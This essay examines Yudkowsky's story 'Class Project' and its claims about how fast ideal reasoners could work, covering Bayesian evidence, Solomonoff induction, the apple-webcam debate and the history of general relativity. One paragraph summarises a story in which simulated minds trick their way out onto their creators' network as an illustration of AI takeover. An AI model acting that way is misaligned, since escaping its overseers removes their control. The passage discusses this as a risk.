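# Yudkowsky's "Class Project": quantum gravity in a month and the speed of ideal reasoning

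## The story and what it claims

*Class Project*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), is a short story in which a teacher gives five students one month to find the correct theory of quantum gravity, a problem physicists have worked on for decades without solving. Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, published it on the blog Overcoming Bias on 31 May 2008, toward the end of a long series of essays on quantum physics and scientific method. The story ends before anyone has an answer. People have argued about it mostly because of the deadline. If careful reasoners could solve the problem in a month, then ordinary science is very slow, and it would be worth knowing why.

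### The physics and the probability theory

Quantum mechanics is the theory of matter and light at small scales. It assigns a complex number, called an amplitude, to every possible arrangement of a system's parts, and the squared size of an amplitude gives the probability of finding that arrangement. General relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory, describes gravity as the curvature of spacetime. Matter and energy curve spacetime, and the curvature determines how they move.

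General relativity and quantum mechanics each work extremely well where physicists have tested them, but problems arise where both should apply. Quantum mechanics allows a lump of matter to be in a combination of two places at once, and general relativity has no rule for the gravity of such a combination. When physicists quantize gravity by the methods that worked for electromagnetism, they get infinities at very short distances, which the usual techniques cannot remove. Quantum gravity is the missing theory that would make gravity and quantum mechanics consistent at all scales.

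The story also leans on Bayesian updating, which means changing the probability of a hypothesis in proportion to how well it predicted what one then observed. For two rival hypotheses the rule is a multiplication:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation under the first hypothesis ÷ its probability under the second)

Suppose the odds of a hypothesis against its rival are 1 to 1,000, and someone then observes something that is 80% likely under the hypothesis and 10% likely under the rival. The odds rise eightfold, to 8 to 1,000. Evidence that doubles the odds counts as one bit, so this observation provides three bits, and ten bits in total would make the two hypotheses about equally likely. The rule determines how far an observation should move a belief, but somebody still has to think of the hypotheses.

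### A world where science is secret

Yudkowsky began the quantum series on 9 April 2008 and indexed it that June in *The Quantum Physics Sequence* (2008). Much of it defends the many-worlds interpretation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* describes as the view that many worlds similar to ours exist in parallel with it, in the same space and time. Yudkowsky thinks the argument about many-worlds should have ended fifty years earlier, and in the last part of the series he asks how so many able physicists missed it. He answers that they followed the scientific method correctly, but that the method lets people believe anything experiments have not yet refuted, whereas probability theory fixes an exact degree of belief for any body of evidence.

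He also made this case in fiction. In *To Spread Science, Keep It Secret* (2008), he imagined an Earth where robed societies guard scientific knowledge behind initiation rites, on the theory that people value what seems scarce. He said he was not seriously proposing this. One of these societies is the Bayesian Conspiracy, a secret order trained in reasoning. Its members are called beisutsukai, a mock-Japanese word that the LessWrong Wiki's *Beisutsukai* entry translates as "Bayes-user". They call the science of our era Eld science.

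Secrecy has a second use in the stories, which is the one that matters for "Class Project". A society that hides its answers can set the great problems again to each new class. In *The Failures of Eld Science*, which Yudkowsky published on 12 May 2008, a student named Brennan observes that Eld scientists announced every solution as soon as they had it, and so used up their supply of deep problems. A physicist could practise applying known theory but not resolving a major confusion, so anyone who faced one was an amateur.

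### The assignment

The story opens in the middle of a lesson. The teacher, Jeffreyssai, is indignant that anyone would aim only to do as well as Einstein. Einstein knew nothing of Bayesian methods or cognitive biases, he says, and took ten years over general relativity, which was "too slow". Yudkowsky had already argued in the essay just before the story, *Einstein's Superpowers* (2008), that people confuse Einstein's fame with a magical gift and so treat any hope of surpassing him as blasphemy. But the essay also lists the willingness to struggle with a problem for years among the conditions of great work, which is slightly at odds with Jeffreyssai's complaint about Einstein's speed.

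Jeffreyssai then gives the five students one month to produce the correct theory of quantum gravity, with no outside help. He has taught them quantum mechanics and general relativity, which is where Eld science ended. Success will earn them a promotion and show that they have "learned speed". He leaves and slams the door.

A student named Taji calls this crazy, because Eld scientists worked on the problem for far longer than a month. Another, Hiriwa, is unmoved: Eld scientists were also still arguing about many-worlds. The group settles on Styrlyn as its leader, and he imposes a procedure. Each student is to write down every approach they can think of, alone, for five minutes. Then each will read out the best one, and nobody may criticize until all five have spoken. The proposals are:

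- Taji assumes that every route Eld science tried is a dead end. The answer must be elegant, with none of string theory's extra dimensions, and he would begin with how a misunderstanding of decoherence (the process by which a quantum system's alternatives stop interfering with one another) led Eld physicists astray.
- Hiriwa wants to strip out of the mathematics whatever allows infinities to arise.
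- Yin wants to eliminate time from the equations, on the strength of an inscription she once found in an abandoned city.
- Styrlyn wants to rewrite quantum mechanics, which describes all the particles of a system jointly, in terms local to each point of space, because curvature is local.
- Brennan, who can think only of the obvious, asks why the energy that sets how fast a quantum state rotates is the same energy that curves spacetime.

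Yin doubts that Eld science could have missed something as plain as Brennan's question. Hiriwa tells her to forget that Eld science existed, and restates the question more sharply, saying that Brennan wants a view in which the two energies are one thing and cannot be separated even in thought. The five think in silence for thirty-seven seconds. Then someone says "I have an idea…", and the story ends.

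In the first comment on the post, Yudkowsky wrote that he was not a physicist, "but, hey, neither is Brennan". Readers who knew more physics replied that Brennan's question has a standard answer, and one joked that on day 26 the class would rediscover string theory.

Nobody in the scene does a Bayesian calculation, because the students are still looking for hypotheses. Styrlyn's rules are sensible for that stage, since having people write alone first keeps them from all drifting toward whatever the first speaker says. The students' reasoning about their predecessors is weaker. Hiriwa treats Eld science as so inept that its decades of failure are little evidence of how hard the problem is, while Taji treats it as competent enough to rule out any route it tried and failed on. They can't both be right, and which of them is closer matters a good deal, because that record of failure is the main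 evidence anyone has about the difficulty of quantum gravity.

### Counting the minutes

The argument for a deadline as short as a month comes from the earlier story. Jeffreyssai asks Brennan how long a major scientific problem should take if nobody wastes any time, and Brennan guesses a year. Jeffreyssai then asks whether it could take a month under the sufficient-evidence condition, where existing experiments provide barely enough evidence to determine the answer in principle and leave no room for misreading. Brennan still thinks a month is unrealistically short. Jeffreyssai replies that thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, or 28,800 at sixteen waking hours a day, which is enough for 5,760 original thoughts if each takes five minutes. He asks whether even a major problem requires that many.

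Brennan asks whether this level of productivity is realistic. Jeffreyssai concedes that it is not, but says that no single problem realistically needs 5,760 insights either, "and yes, it has been done".

The reply has some force. Even at one good idea a day, a month yields thirty, which may well be more than general relativity needed. So a lack of thinking time does not explain why physicists took decades. But this calculation leaves out how hard each idea is to find. Suppose a problem needs *n* insights, one after another, and each five-minute attempt at the next one succeeds with probability *p*. The solver then needs *n*/*p* attempts on average, and the month allows 5,760. For twenty insights, the month is enough on average only if at least about one attempt in 288 succeeds. If one in 5,000 succeeds, they take 100,000 attempts, or about seventeen months of doing nothing else. Wrong ideas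 that look right for a week add to the time, and so do the calculations needed to tell them apart from good ones.

Order also matters, because nobody can start on a step that depends on one still missing. Yudkowsky saw this, since at the end of the same lesson Jeffreyssai gives the five students 480 minutes for a smaller puzzle and tells them that it needs at most 480 insights, with no more than 96 in series. By that count, a class of five can have 28,800 thoughts in a month, but only 5,760 can come one after another. Adding students speeds up the search for each insight without reducing the number that must be found in sequence.

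A commenter on the story called the deadline a huge planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a task will take. The commenter objected that Jeffreyssai was setting a rigid date for a breakthrough when past breakthroughs are few and very different from one another. That statistical point seems right. Jeffreyssai's better evidence is his remark that it has been done. He does not say by whom, though Yin has just mentioned hearing that Schrödinger found his equation in a month.

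In *On Really Trying*, the essayist Gwern attributes the students' advantage to knowing for certain that the old theory is wrong, whereas a working scientist only suspects that a better one exists. The students will therefore discard hard-won ideas rather than waste effort patching them. Gwern doubts that their training matters much and thinks the great physicists of the past would do as well if given the necessary data and a few months under threat of death. Gwern's examples include the statistician George Dantzig, who arrived late to a lecture, mistook two unsolved problems on the blackboard for homework, and solved them.

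People retell stories like this because they ended well, and nobody records the students who mistook an open problem for homework and got nowhere. The point also applies poorly to quantum gravity. Physicists have known for decades that general relativity and quantum mechanics cannot both be the whole truth, so they already have the advantage that Gwern describes, but they have not found the theory. They have no assurance that the existing evidence is enough to find it.

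### What readers did with it

In May 2012 LessWrong, the forum that by then hosted Yudkowsky's essays, reposted them one by one for discussion. When *Class Project* came up, a reader called komponisto wanted to carry the project out. He proposed a community for mathematical and scientific research outside academia, and expected easy discoveries in almost every field, including quantum gravity. Another reader, shminux, asked why Yudkowsky and the forum's regulars had not made any of these discoveries, and pointed out that after four years there was still no experimental evidence that Bayesian training helped anyone with fundamental research. Someone answered that nobody had yet run the experiment. Komponisto added that he had meant a culture in which people feel allowed to try to understand things, not the mathematics of probability, which every scientist can look up.

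Shminux then called the story a falsifiable model that the intervening years had falsified. Others objected that it was fiction, or at most a wish that training could make people far better researchers. One of them thought the improvement in the story was unrealistically large, because even well-understood technical material takes so long to learn. The LessWrong wiki was also confusing on this point. An early version of its entry on the beisutsukai stated that they consider a month a reasonable time for quantum gravity, and editors later replaced the sentence with a neutral description of the stories.

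The story has lasted better as a training ideal. The LessWrong writer Raemon adopted it as a goal and looked for a version that people could practise now. He chose *Thinking Physics*, a textbook of multiple-choice puzzles, and asked people to reason through each one, write down a probability for every option, and aim to be 95% confident and correct. After two weeks of practice, he got four of the five final questions right, one short of his target. Five questions are too few to show much, and puzzles with answers printed in the book are very different from open problems. Raemon (2023), in *Feedback-loops, Deliberate Practice, and Transfer Learning*, traced a larger programme of rationality training back to these exercises. Yudkowsky is cautious in his own fiction about what such training can do. In a later story, *Final Words*, Jeffreyssai doubts that anyone can reach mastery through the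 monastery alone, and says that a student must first go as far as possible and fail honestly.

Around 2023 a reader named Ulisse Mini rewrote part of the scene in a comment under the original post. In his version the problem is to formalize corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it, and Taji assumes that every approach LessWrong has tried is a blind alley. Mini wrote only a few lines and said he had no time for more.

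### Four claims in one deadline

The quarrel of 2012 went in circles partly because the month bundles together four claims, and evidence for one of them may say nothing about the others:

1. People who expect speed of themselves think faster.
2. Scientific institutions waste evidence, so that researchers reach conclusions later than their data allow.
3. An ideal reasoner, one that draws from its data everything probability theory allows, needs far less data than scientists use.
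4. A small group of well-trained people could find the theory of quantum gravity in a month from existing data.

Jeffreyssai teaches the claim about expecting speed more openly than the others, but he does not mean haste. When Brennan answers by reflex that he would change his mind in less than a second, Jeffreyssai shouts at him, then accepts an estimate of five minutes to an hour. The lesson can still backfire. *Patience and Willingness to Be Slow* (2025) is a student's account of absorbing the ideal from rationalist writing and becoming anxious, which made learning harder. The student also made too many errors when rushing in exams. This is one person's experience, but the story provides no stronger evidence that expecting speed helps.

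Yudkowsky's main example of wasted evidence is physicists' slow acceptance of many-worlds, but the example is disputed. A critic in the 2012 thread argued that the real failing of most physicists is settling for equations that work, and that many-worlds has yet to explain where the probabilities in quantum mechanics come from. Yudkowsky himself lists that question as open in his index. He also grants that science demands overwhelming evidence because it does not rely on individuals being rational. Some of the delay therefore protects against confident people who are wrong.

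The claim about an ideal reasoner is more mathematical than psychological, and Yudkowsky argued for it separately that same month in another story, "That Alien Message". It could be true even if the claim about quantum gravity is false. Five people with paper and pencils may fall so far short of the ideal that its speed is no guide to theirs. If several theories of quantum gravity fit existing experiments equally well, the sufficient-evidence condition fails, and even an ideal reasoner would still have more than one candidate theory after a month.

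## How much an ideal reasoner could learn from little data

Yudkowsky's case for the ideal reasoner begins with the point that the scientific method has no rule for finding hypotheses. In his essay *Faster Than Science* (20 May 2008), he argues that when there are many possible answers, finding the right one takes far more evidence than confirming it afterwards.

### Finding a hypothesis and confirming it

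His example is the set of all equations that 32 bits can specify. There are 2³² of them, or about 4.3 billion. Suppose that they are equally likely and that exactly one is correct, so that its odds start at 1 to 4.3 billion. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so getting there takes

log₂(2³² ÷ 9) ≈ 28.8 bits.

Going from 10% to 90% confidence raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 9 to 1, a factor of 81, which takes about 6.3 bits of evidence. So by the time a scientist can reasonably give an equation a 10% chance of being right, they already have more than four-fifths of the evidence needed for 90% confidence. An experimental result that had a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the old theory adds at most 13.3 bits. Yudkowsky concludes that a physicist who proposes the right equation before the decisive experiment must already have processed most of the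 evidence for it, perhaps without knowing it.

Yudkowsky had applied the same reasoning to Einstein in *Einstein's Arrogance*, in September 2007. When a journalist asked Einstein in 1919 what he would do if Arthur Eddington's eclipse observations disagreed with general relativity, he answered that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky thinks this was less arrogant than it sounds. Picking one hypothesis out of 100 million takes about 27 bits, and a 20-bit test, which a wrong hypothesis passes one time in a million, would leave about a hundred candidates. If general relativity took 29.3 bits to single out, it would be quite a coincidence for Einstein's reading to have given him 29.5, enough to find the theory but barely enough to make it more likely than not, so he probably had much more.

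The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that most theorists believe in their theories and are wrong, so Einstein may just have been lucky. Suppose a thousand physicists each have 20 of the 30 bits that a theory requires, and each backs one of the roughly thousand remaining candidates. On average one of them will be right, and people will remember him, although his evidence justified only about 0.1% confidence. Being right is therefore weaker evidence of having had good reasons than Yudkowsky suggests. But a class of five that must agree on one answer by the end of the month can't back many candidates at once. It needs nearly all the evidence in advance, which is why so much depends on Jeffreyssai's sufficient-evidence condition.

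### Seven pictures in seventy years

*That Alien Message* is a story about how much people who were very good at inference could learn from a few pictures. In the story, the average IQ on Earth is 140, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars scattered around the galaxy begin to change brightness, one each second, always by a factor of exactly 256, and with timing that makes sense only from Earth. The brighter and dimmer stars form a string of ones and zeros, which stops after a month and a half and 4,194,304 bits.

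The scientists work out the format from the repetitions. The bits fall into groups of 32, neighbouring groups are nearly alike, and the message starts roughly repeating after 512 groups. That suggests a picture 512 cells wide and 256 high. But the cells vary less from side to side than up and down, unlike those in an ordinary flat picture. After years of work two theories survive. One is that the picture is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another. The other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by a fixed rule. The scientists show bright students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224, to guard against theories that merely fit what everyone has already seen.

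The second picture arrives ten years after the first. Its first 128 bits are consistent with small movements in the five-dimensional space and look nothing like the next state of any leading automaton. Physicists then propose laws of motion. They have to make a major correction after the third picture, because it takes at least three positions to reveal an acceleration. From the fifth onward, the pictures look almost exactly as predicted.

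Each picture would fit in half a megabyte, but a planet of unusually clever people spends ten years thinking about each one. Their success is fictional, so at most it suggests that people can make up for missing data with more thought. Jeffreyssai gives his students little time to think as well as little data. Their 28,800 waking minutes are far less than the time physicists have already spent on quantum gravity.

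Yudkowsky draws the moral that even Einstein made very inefficient use of what he saw. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity by "the third frame of a falling apple". It might still favor Newton's theory, but Einstein's would be a hypothesis "under direct consideration". The humans in the story live in a simulation and think far faster than the aliens running it. In the second half, they trick their way onto the aliens' network and build self-assembling machines in the outside world within three alien days. Yudkowsky uses this to illustrate what a fast enough AI could do to us.

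### The limit and the ideal

Yudkowsky agrees that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from a given amount of data. On average, one more bit removes at most half of the remaining probability. To see why, suppose that every surviving hypothesis makes a definite prediction of the next bit, and that those predicting a 1 have a combined probability of *q*. With probability *q* the bit is a 1, which eliminates the hypotheses that predicted a 0, with their share of 1 − *q*. With probability 1 − *q* the bit is a 0 and eliminates the share *q*. The average loss is

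*q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q* = 2*q*(1 − *q*),

which is largest, at one half, when *q* is one half. If the hypotheses mostly agree already and *q* is 0.99, the average loss is only 2%. A picture of four million bits could in principle single out one hypothesis among 2 to the power of four million, but only if nobody could predict any of its bits from the others. Real pictures are nothing like that.

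Yudkowsky uses Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, as his model of an ideal reasoner. Every computer program counts as a hypothesis about the data. A program that is ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit of length halves the weight. The reasoner throws out every program whose output conflicts with the data so far, then predicts the next bit by taking a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

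This method learns fast when the truth is simple. The reasoner's surprise at a bit can be measured as log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability it had given that bit. If some program of ℓ bits generates the data, that program always keeps its starting weight, so the reasoner's total surprise is at most ℓ bits, however much data it sees. An ideal reasoner would therefore accumulate only a few hundred bits of surprise in learning a short enough law of nature, whereas a single photograph contains millions of bits.

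No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. If a program could compute its predictions, a second program could run the first at every step and output whichever bit had the lower predicted probability. The resulting sequence would be computable, so the predictor's total surprise on it would have to be finite. But the predictor would give each actual bit a probability of one half or less, so its surprise would grow by at least one bit at every step, forever. This is a contradiction, so the first program can't exist. Exact computation is impossible because some programs run forever without producing another bit, and no general procedure can identify all of them.

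Programmers can still approximate the method, but Yudkowsky does not predict that anything will reach the ideal. He would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will not come close to using its senses efficiently. He objects when people hear that there is a limit and assume it must be near human performance. The objection seems logically right to me, but it doesn't settle how much information three particular frames contain.

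### What three frames of an apple contain

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replied to the apple passage in April 2023. The reply begins with concessions. Two frames in which the apple has turned slightly might be enough to infer a solid object in three dimensions, and a third frame might reveal acceleration. After that the returns diminish quickly, because each new frame is so much like the last. More pixels don't help much either, since a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records hardly more than a Game Boy camera would.

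A rough calculation supports titotal here. If the webcam takes thirty frames a second and one pixel covers a millimetre, the apple falls about 11 millimetres, or 11 pixels, farther between the second and third frames than between the first and second. That difference is the only useful number the motion yields, and its error is perhaps one or two pixels. Any theory with a constant downward pull fits it. General relativity's corrections to Newton at the Earth's surface are smaller than one part in a billion.

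Newton's own theory is hard enough to get from such a video, because it says that all masses attract each other, and apples attract each other far too weakly for a camera to show it. For two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart, the force is

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ ÷ *r*² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) ÷ 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons,

and dividing by the mass gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. The post has an acceleration roughly ten times too small, and so has the apples taking five days to drift together in empty space when they would need a little over one. The argument survives the correction. In ten seconds each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres, a dozen or so atoms' width, while a gentle breeze pushes it several billion times harder than the other apple pulls.

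An observer who had seen only two apples falling side by side, without approaching each other, might reasonably take this as evidence against Newton's theory of gravity. Other explanations look simpler than Newton's, which needs an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple. The ground might exert the same pull on everything, objects might accelerate unless something stops them, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. The spaceship is an awkward example for titotal, though, because Einstein's theory began from the thought that gravity and acceleration feel the same.

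Finally, titotal admits that the apple and grass illustrating the post are computer graphics, and that their code used neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A reasoner that sees only pictures has to consider that it may be watching a simulation, whose makers would probably have used whatever physics needed the least computation and still looked right.

### "Considers" and "believes"

Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky wrote that general relativity would be under consideration. titotal takes him to mean that the superintelligence would give Newton's theory a high probability after three frames, and Einstein's a decently high one after one frame of an apple and one of grass. titotal defends this reading by arguing that merely writing down the equations would be no achievement, since a monkey at a typewriter could do it.

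The weaker reading also has a problem. A Solomonoff reasoner gives some weight to every computable hypothesis before it has seen anything, so in that sense it considers general relativity before it sees the apple. The claim is interesting only if "consider" means something like ranking the theory high enough to be worth testing. Whether general relativity would rank that high after three frames depends almost entirely on how simple it is compared with its rivals, since the frames hardly distinguish them.

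The best replies to titotal concern this comparison. In the comments on *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, one reader pointed out that Newton's inverse-square law is also what general relativity predicts when gravity is weak, so observing it would favour neither theory. Anyone who prefers Newton has to do so on simplicity, and Einstein's equations are short:

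*R*μν − ½*Rg*μν + Λ*g*μν = κ*T*μν

titotal answered that the symbols hide a lot of machinery, and that Newton's theory takes fewer lines of code to simulate. The reader replied that what is cheap to simulate and what is simple to state are different things, and Solomonoff induction rewards only short programs, however long they take to run. titotal then granted that general relativity could count as simpler for someone who knew what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, but not for a machine with three pictures. The reader did not defend the three-frame claim and thought it might be an overstatement.

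Another commenter reported that Yudkowsky puts the laws of physics at about 500 bits. Even if that is right, a program that reproduces the frames also has to specify that there is a camera, that it is on a planet with apples, and how the light reaches the sensor. One reader expected this extra material to be much longer than the laws, so that an ideal reasoner might prefer a universe with more complicated laws from which the pixels are easier to derive. Someone else thought a megabyte would be enough for the extra material. Nobody in the thread calculated the length, and I don't know of a calculation that settles it.

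Yudkowsky anticipated part of this objection. In *Einstein's Speed* (2008) he imagined physicists on another Earth who reach general relativity by patching Newton's theory one correction at a time. They insist that nobody could have found it from the orbit of Mercury alone, because many ad hoc theories fit that orbit equally well. Yudkowsky replies that in our world, Einstein reached the theory by thinking about principles and used Mercury only to check it. But Einstein had centuries of physics to draw principles from, which a reasoner watching an apple through a webcam would lack.

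### Simplicity and prior knowledge

A theory's length depends on the language it is written in. The same commenter who defended Einstein's equations suspected that titotal had counted the length of the definition of curved space but not that of flat space. By a standard result in the theory of program length, the shortest description of anything in language A is at most *c* bits longer than in language B, where *c* is the length of a program in A that translates B. The constant is the same for every hypothesis, so enough data will outweigh it. But a constant of only 100 bits could change the starting odds between two theories by a factor of about 10³⁰. When the data fit two theories equally well, as with Newton's and Einstein's accounts of the apple, more such data won't correct the odds set by the choice of language.

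Giving the machine a language suited to our universe would mean giving it knowledge. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), by a pseudonymous computer scientist who has worked at Amazon and Google Brain, makes this the main objection. The essay argues that a superintelligent mind that knows nothing about the world is impossible, because intelligence largely consists of patterns a system has already stored. Even a mind's built-in preferences among hypotheses are a kind of knowledge that has to come from somewhere. In the 2009 discussion of SforSingularity's *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, a LessWrong commenter had similarly argued that a reasoner with a truly neutral preference for simplicity must rule out a great many other universes before it gets to ours.

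"Impossible" is too strong, since Solomonoff induction defines a reasoner that starts with almost no knowledge, although nobody could build a machine to run it. The essay is more convincing about the limits of computation. A map of a few hundred cities contains everything needed to find the shortest route through them, but trying every route would take longer than the age of the universe. Cleverer methods solve many problems of that size, so a problem too large for brute force may still be solvable. Still, data can determine an answer that nobody is able to compute. The sufficient-evidence condition in "Class Project" therefore guarantees only that the answer follows from existing experiments, and the students still have to find it.

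### A test on a smaller message

In June 2022, after a dispute about whether anything like the story could happen, a LessWrong user posted a puzzle on the forum. Readers got a binary file, supposedly from a friend at NASA, and had two weeks to describe the process that had produced it, working together if they wished. The file contained 2,095 64-bit numbers, about a thirtieth as much data as one picture in the story.

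A short program had generated the file from three starting numbers, 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5. At each step the program took the next two numbers in the queue, *a* and *b*. If both were between −2 and 2, it added *ab* + 1, *a* − *b* and *b* − *a* to the end of the queue. Otherwise it took only *a* and added *a*/2 to the end. Readers first noticed that the file made sense as floating-point numbers, the format computers normally use for decimals, and then that some numbers were exactly half of earlier ones. Within two days one reader had posted a program that reproduced the file exactly.

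The organiser counted this as a point in favour of intelligence but thought the puzzle had been too easy. The encoding was standard, and the file recorded everything the hidden process did. A video of an apple records only a tiny part of a very large process, and the effects of gravity are mixed with those of light, air and the camera. In the comments on a follow-up puzzle, *Challenge*, a reader added that real aliens who wanted an answer would use repetition and simple shapes to make their message easy to decode, whereas natural data isn't designed to be decoded.

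Defenders of the apple claim have mostly kept to its weaker form. In a later argument among readers of the newsletter Understanding AI, one claimed only that general relativity would be among the hypotheses such an intelligence considered. Yudkowsky has since made a claim that is easier to believe. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an entry in the online supplement to his and Nate Soares's 2025 book about the danger of superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that Einstein's theory need not have taken eight years to test. A civilisation with spaceflight could have tested it in less than a day by comparing clocks on satellites. This reasoner can choose and run an experiment, unlike Jeffreyssai's students, who have only the experiments that other people have already done. Being able to experiment would also answer much of titotal's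 complaint about apples and webcams.

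## How fast Einstein and Schrödinger worked, and attempts to repeat such discoveries with AI

The discovery of general relativity is Yudkowsky's best evidence that existing experiments can be enough to find a new theory. In *Einstein's Speed* he describes it as an inference from laws that physicists already knew. In 1905 Einstein had removed absolute speed from physics, so that nobody in a closed room could tell how fast the room was moving. He then wanted to remove absolute acceleration too. He also knew that the mass that resists a push always equals the mass that gravity pulls on. That would be an odd coincidence unless gravity were a kind of inertia, with planets following the straightest possible paths through curved spacetime. On this account, Einstein wrote down the simplest theory with the properties he wanted, and found at the end that it gave the correct orbit for Mercury.

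Yudkowsky considers this ordinary Bayesian updating, in which Einstein's hypotheses were about what physical laws are like in general and his data were the known laws. From those laws, Einstein could predict the form of the next one without measuring its effects precisely.

Yudkowsky warns that the people remembered for a discovery are those who reached the answer first, and they tend to be the ones who guessed correctly from the least evidence. He advises using all the evidence one can get, and reminds readers of famous cases where armchair reasoning failed. One commenter asked what percentage of the scientists who used Einstein's method had been right, and suggested Marx and Freud as failures. The question is fair, but it has no good answer. Yudkowsky thinks luck can't explain Einstein's success, because the space of theories is too large and Einstein was right several times in a row.

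But he also wrongly claims that Einstein got through years of armchair reasoning without making any mistake that needed further experimental evidence to correct it.

### From 1907 to November 1915

Einstein began working toward general relativity in 1907, while writing a review of relativity. He realized that acceleration mimics gravity, so someone in a closed room can't tell whether the room is accelerating through empty space or standing on the ground. Yudkowsky gives a stronger version, in which one can't tell whether the room or the rest of the universe is accelerating. A commenter objected that people can measure their own acceleration. Einstein also hoped for the stronger version, and it guided his work, but the historian Michel Janssen has argued that he never achieved it, because general relativity still distinguishes accelerated motion from free fall.

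For the next three and a half years Einstein published nothing more on gravity and worked mainly on quantum problems. The "ten years" that Jeffreyssai complains about start from special relativity, so they include this period. In 1911 Einstein predicted that the Sun would bend starlight, but by only half the correct amount. Rain in 1912 and war in 1914 prevented astronomers from testing this prediction before he corrected it.

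In 1912 Einstein realised that he needed the mathematics of curved spaces and turned to his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician in Zurich. In the historian John Norton's reconstruction, which Zahavy (2026) follows in *LLMs can't jump*, Grossmann identified the right measure of curvature and derived from it a quantity almost identical to the one in the final theory. The two men dropped it because it did not seem to reduce to Newton's law for weak, static fields. Their geometry was right, but they had wrongly assumed that space stays flat in such fields. In mid-1913 they published a different theory, now called the *Entwurf* (German for "draft"), whose equations had no clear geometric meaning and held only in certain coordinate systems.

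Later that year Einstein found the hole argument, which seemed to prove that he could not do better. If the equations of gravity hold in every coordinate system, we can take one solution and smoothly relabel only the points inside a region of spacetime with no matter, the hole, and the relabelled field will still solve the equations. If we then treat the new labels as the old coordinates, we get a second solution with the same matter and the same field outside the hole, but different field values at the same coordinates inside. The matter would then not determine the gravitational field, so Einstein gave up on equations that hold in every coordinate system.

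Einstein wrongly assumed that a coordinate point has an identity independent of the field that fixes its distance from everything else. The two solutions contain the same meetings of particles and light rays, so they describe the same physical situation. Einstein explained this in letters around the end of 1915, after he had returned to the idea he had abandoned.

The draft theory also got Mercury wrong. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slowly from one orbit to the next. After allowing for the pull of the other planets, astronomers of the time had about 45 seconds of arc per century left to explain, give or take 5. (The modern figure is 43.) Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated in 1913 that the draft theory gave 18. In general relativity the shift per orbit is

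Δφ = 6π*GM* ÷ (*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)),

where *M* is the Sun's mass, *a* is half the length of the orbit and *e* measures how elongated it is. For Mercury this comes to 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 0.1035 seconds of arc, and Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which makes 43.

Einstein kept the draft theory for two more years, even though its figure for Mercury, 18 arcseconds per century, was wrong. When he gave it up, he told the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that it failed for rotating systems, that it got Mercury wrong, and that his argument that its equations were the only possible ones did not work. In November 1915 he submitted a paper every week, while the mathematician David Hilbert worked on the same problem. The first paper, on 4 November, proposed new equations, and the second revised them a week later. On 18 November he announced that they gave the right orbit for Mercury, and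 on 25 November he presented the final version.

Historians disagree about how Einstein returned to the right equations. Norton emphasises his return to the mathematics he had rejected in 1913. Janssen and Jürgen Renn argue that he mostly repaired the draft theory on physical grounds, and that he exaggerated in later life when he said he had picked the most natural mathematical candidate. If they are right, Yudkowsky's picture of Einstein writing down the simplest theory comes partly from Einstein's own later account.

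### What Aaronson's correction changes

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson brought up this history in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay in 2008. He wrote that the hole argument had sent Einstein on a long detour, and that a main reason he returned was a figure for Mercury that was too small by a factor of 2. Yudkowsky replied, "Correction accepted." Aaronson seems right about Mercury, but the hole argument can't have started the detour because it came after the draft theory. It did give Einstein a reason to stay on the detour.

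Einstein therefore did need evidence to pull him back, but Mercury can't have supplied much of the evidence that singled out his theory. If a wrong theory might have predicted anything from 0 to 100 seconds of arc, it would land within 5 of the observed value about one time in ten, so the match provided a little over three bits. If general relativity took 29 bits to single out, as in Yudkowsky's earlier illustration, about 26 came from somewhere else. The obvious source is the known laws, which had a great deal of measurement behind them, including Loránd Eötvös's confirmation, to about one part in a billion, that inertial and gravitational mass are equal. A commenter added that other people had done most of the narrowing, since Einstein inherited the conservation laws and the geometry.

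Einstein and Grossmann had nearly everything they needed by early 1913, but their own mistakes took up much of the next two and a half years. This detour helps the case for an ideal reasoner, which would not have made those mistakes and could have finished much sooner. Five students would certainly make some mistakes, and to find them they would need an observation to check their work against, as Einstein had with Mercury's orbit.

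### Schrödinger's winter

Yin's remark about Schrödinger, the story's one precedent for a month's work, is roughly accurate. In early November 1925 Erwin Schrödinger was reading the thesis of Louis de Broglie, who had proposed the year before that every particle has a wavelength λ = *h*/*p*, where *h* is Planck's constant and *p* is the particle's momentum. Schrödinger gave a talk on the thesis in Zurich. The physicist Felix Bloch remembered a colleague, Peter Debye, remarking that dealing properly with waves required a wave equation. Schrödinger worked on one over Christmas in the Alpine resort of Arosa, and a journal received his first paper on it on 27 January 1926.

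With de Broglie's formula in hand, the equation itself takes only a few lines. A steady wave ψ of wavelength λ obeys

∇²ψ + (2π/λ)²ψ = 0,

where ∇² measures how sharply the wave bends in space. A particle of mass *m* with total energy *E* and potential energy *V* has *p*² = 2*m*(*E* − *V*). Substituting λ = *h*/*p* gives

∇²ψ + (8π²*m*/*h*²)(*E* − *V*)ψ = 0.

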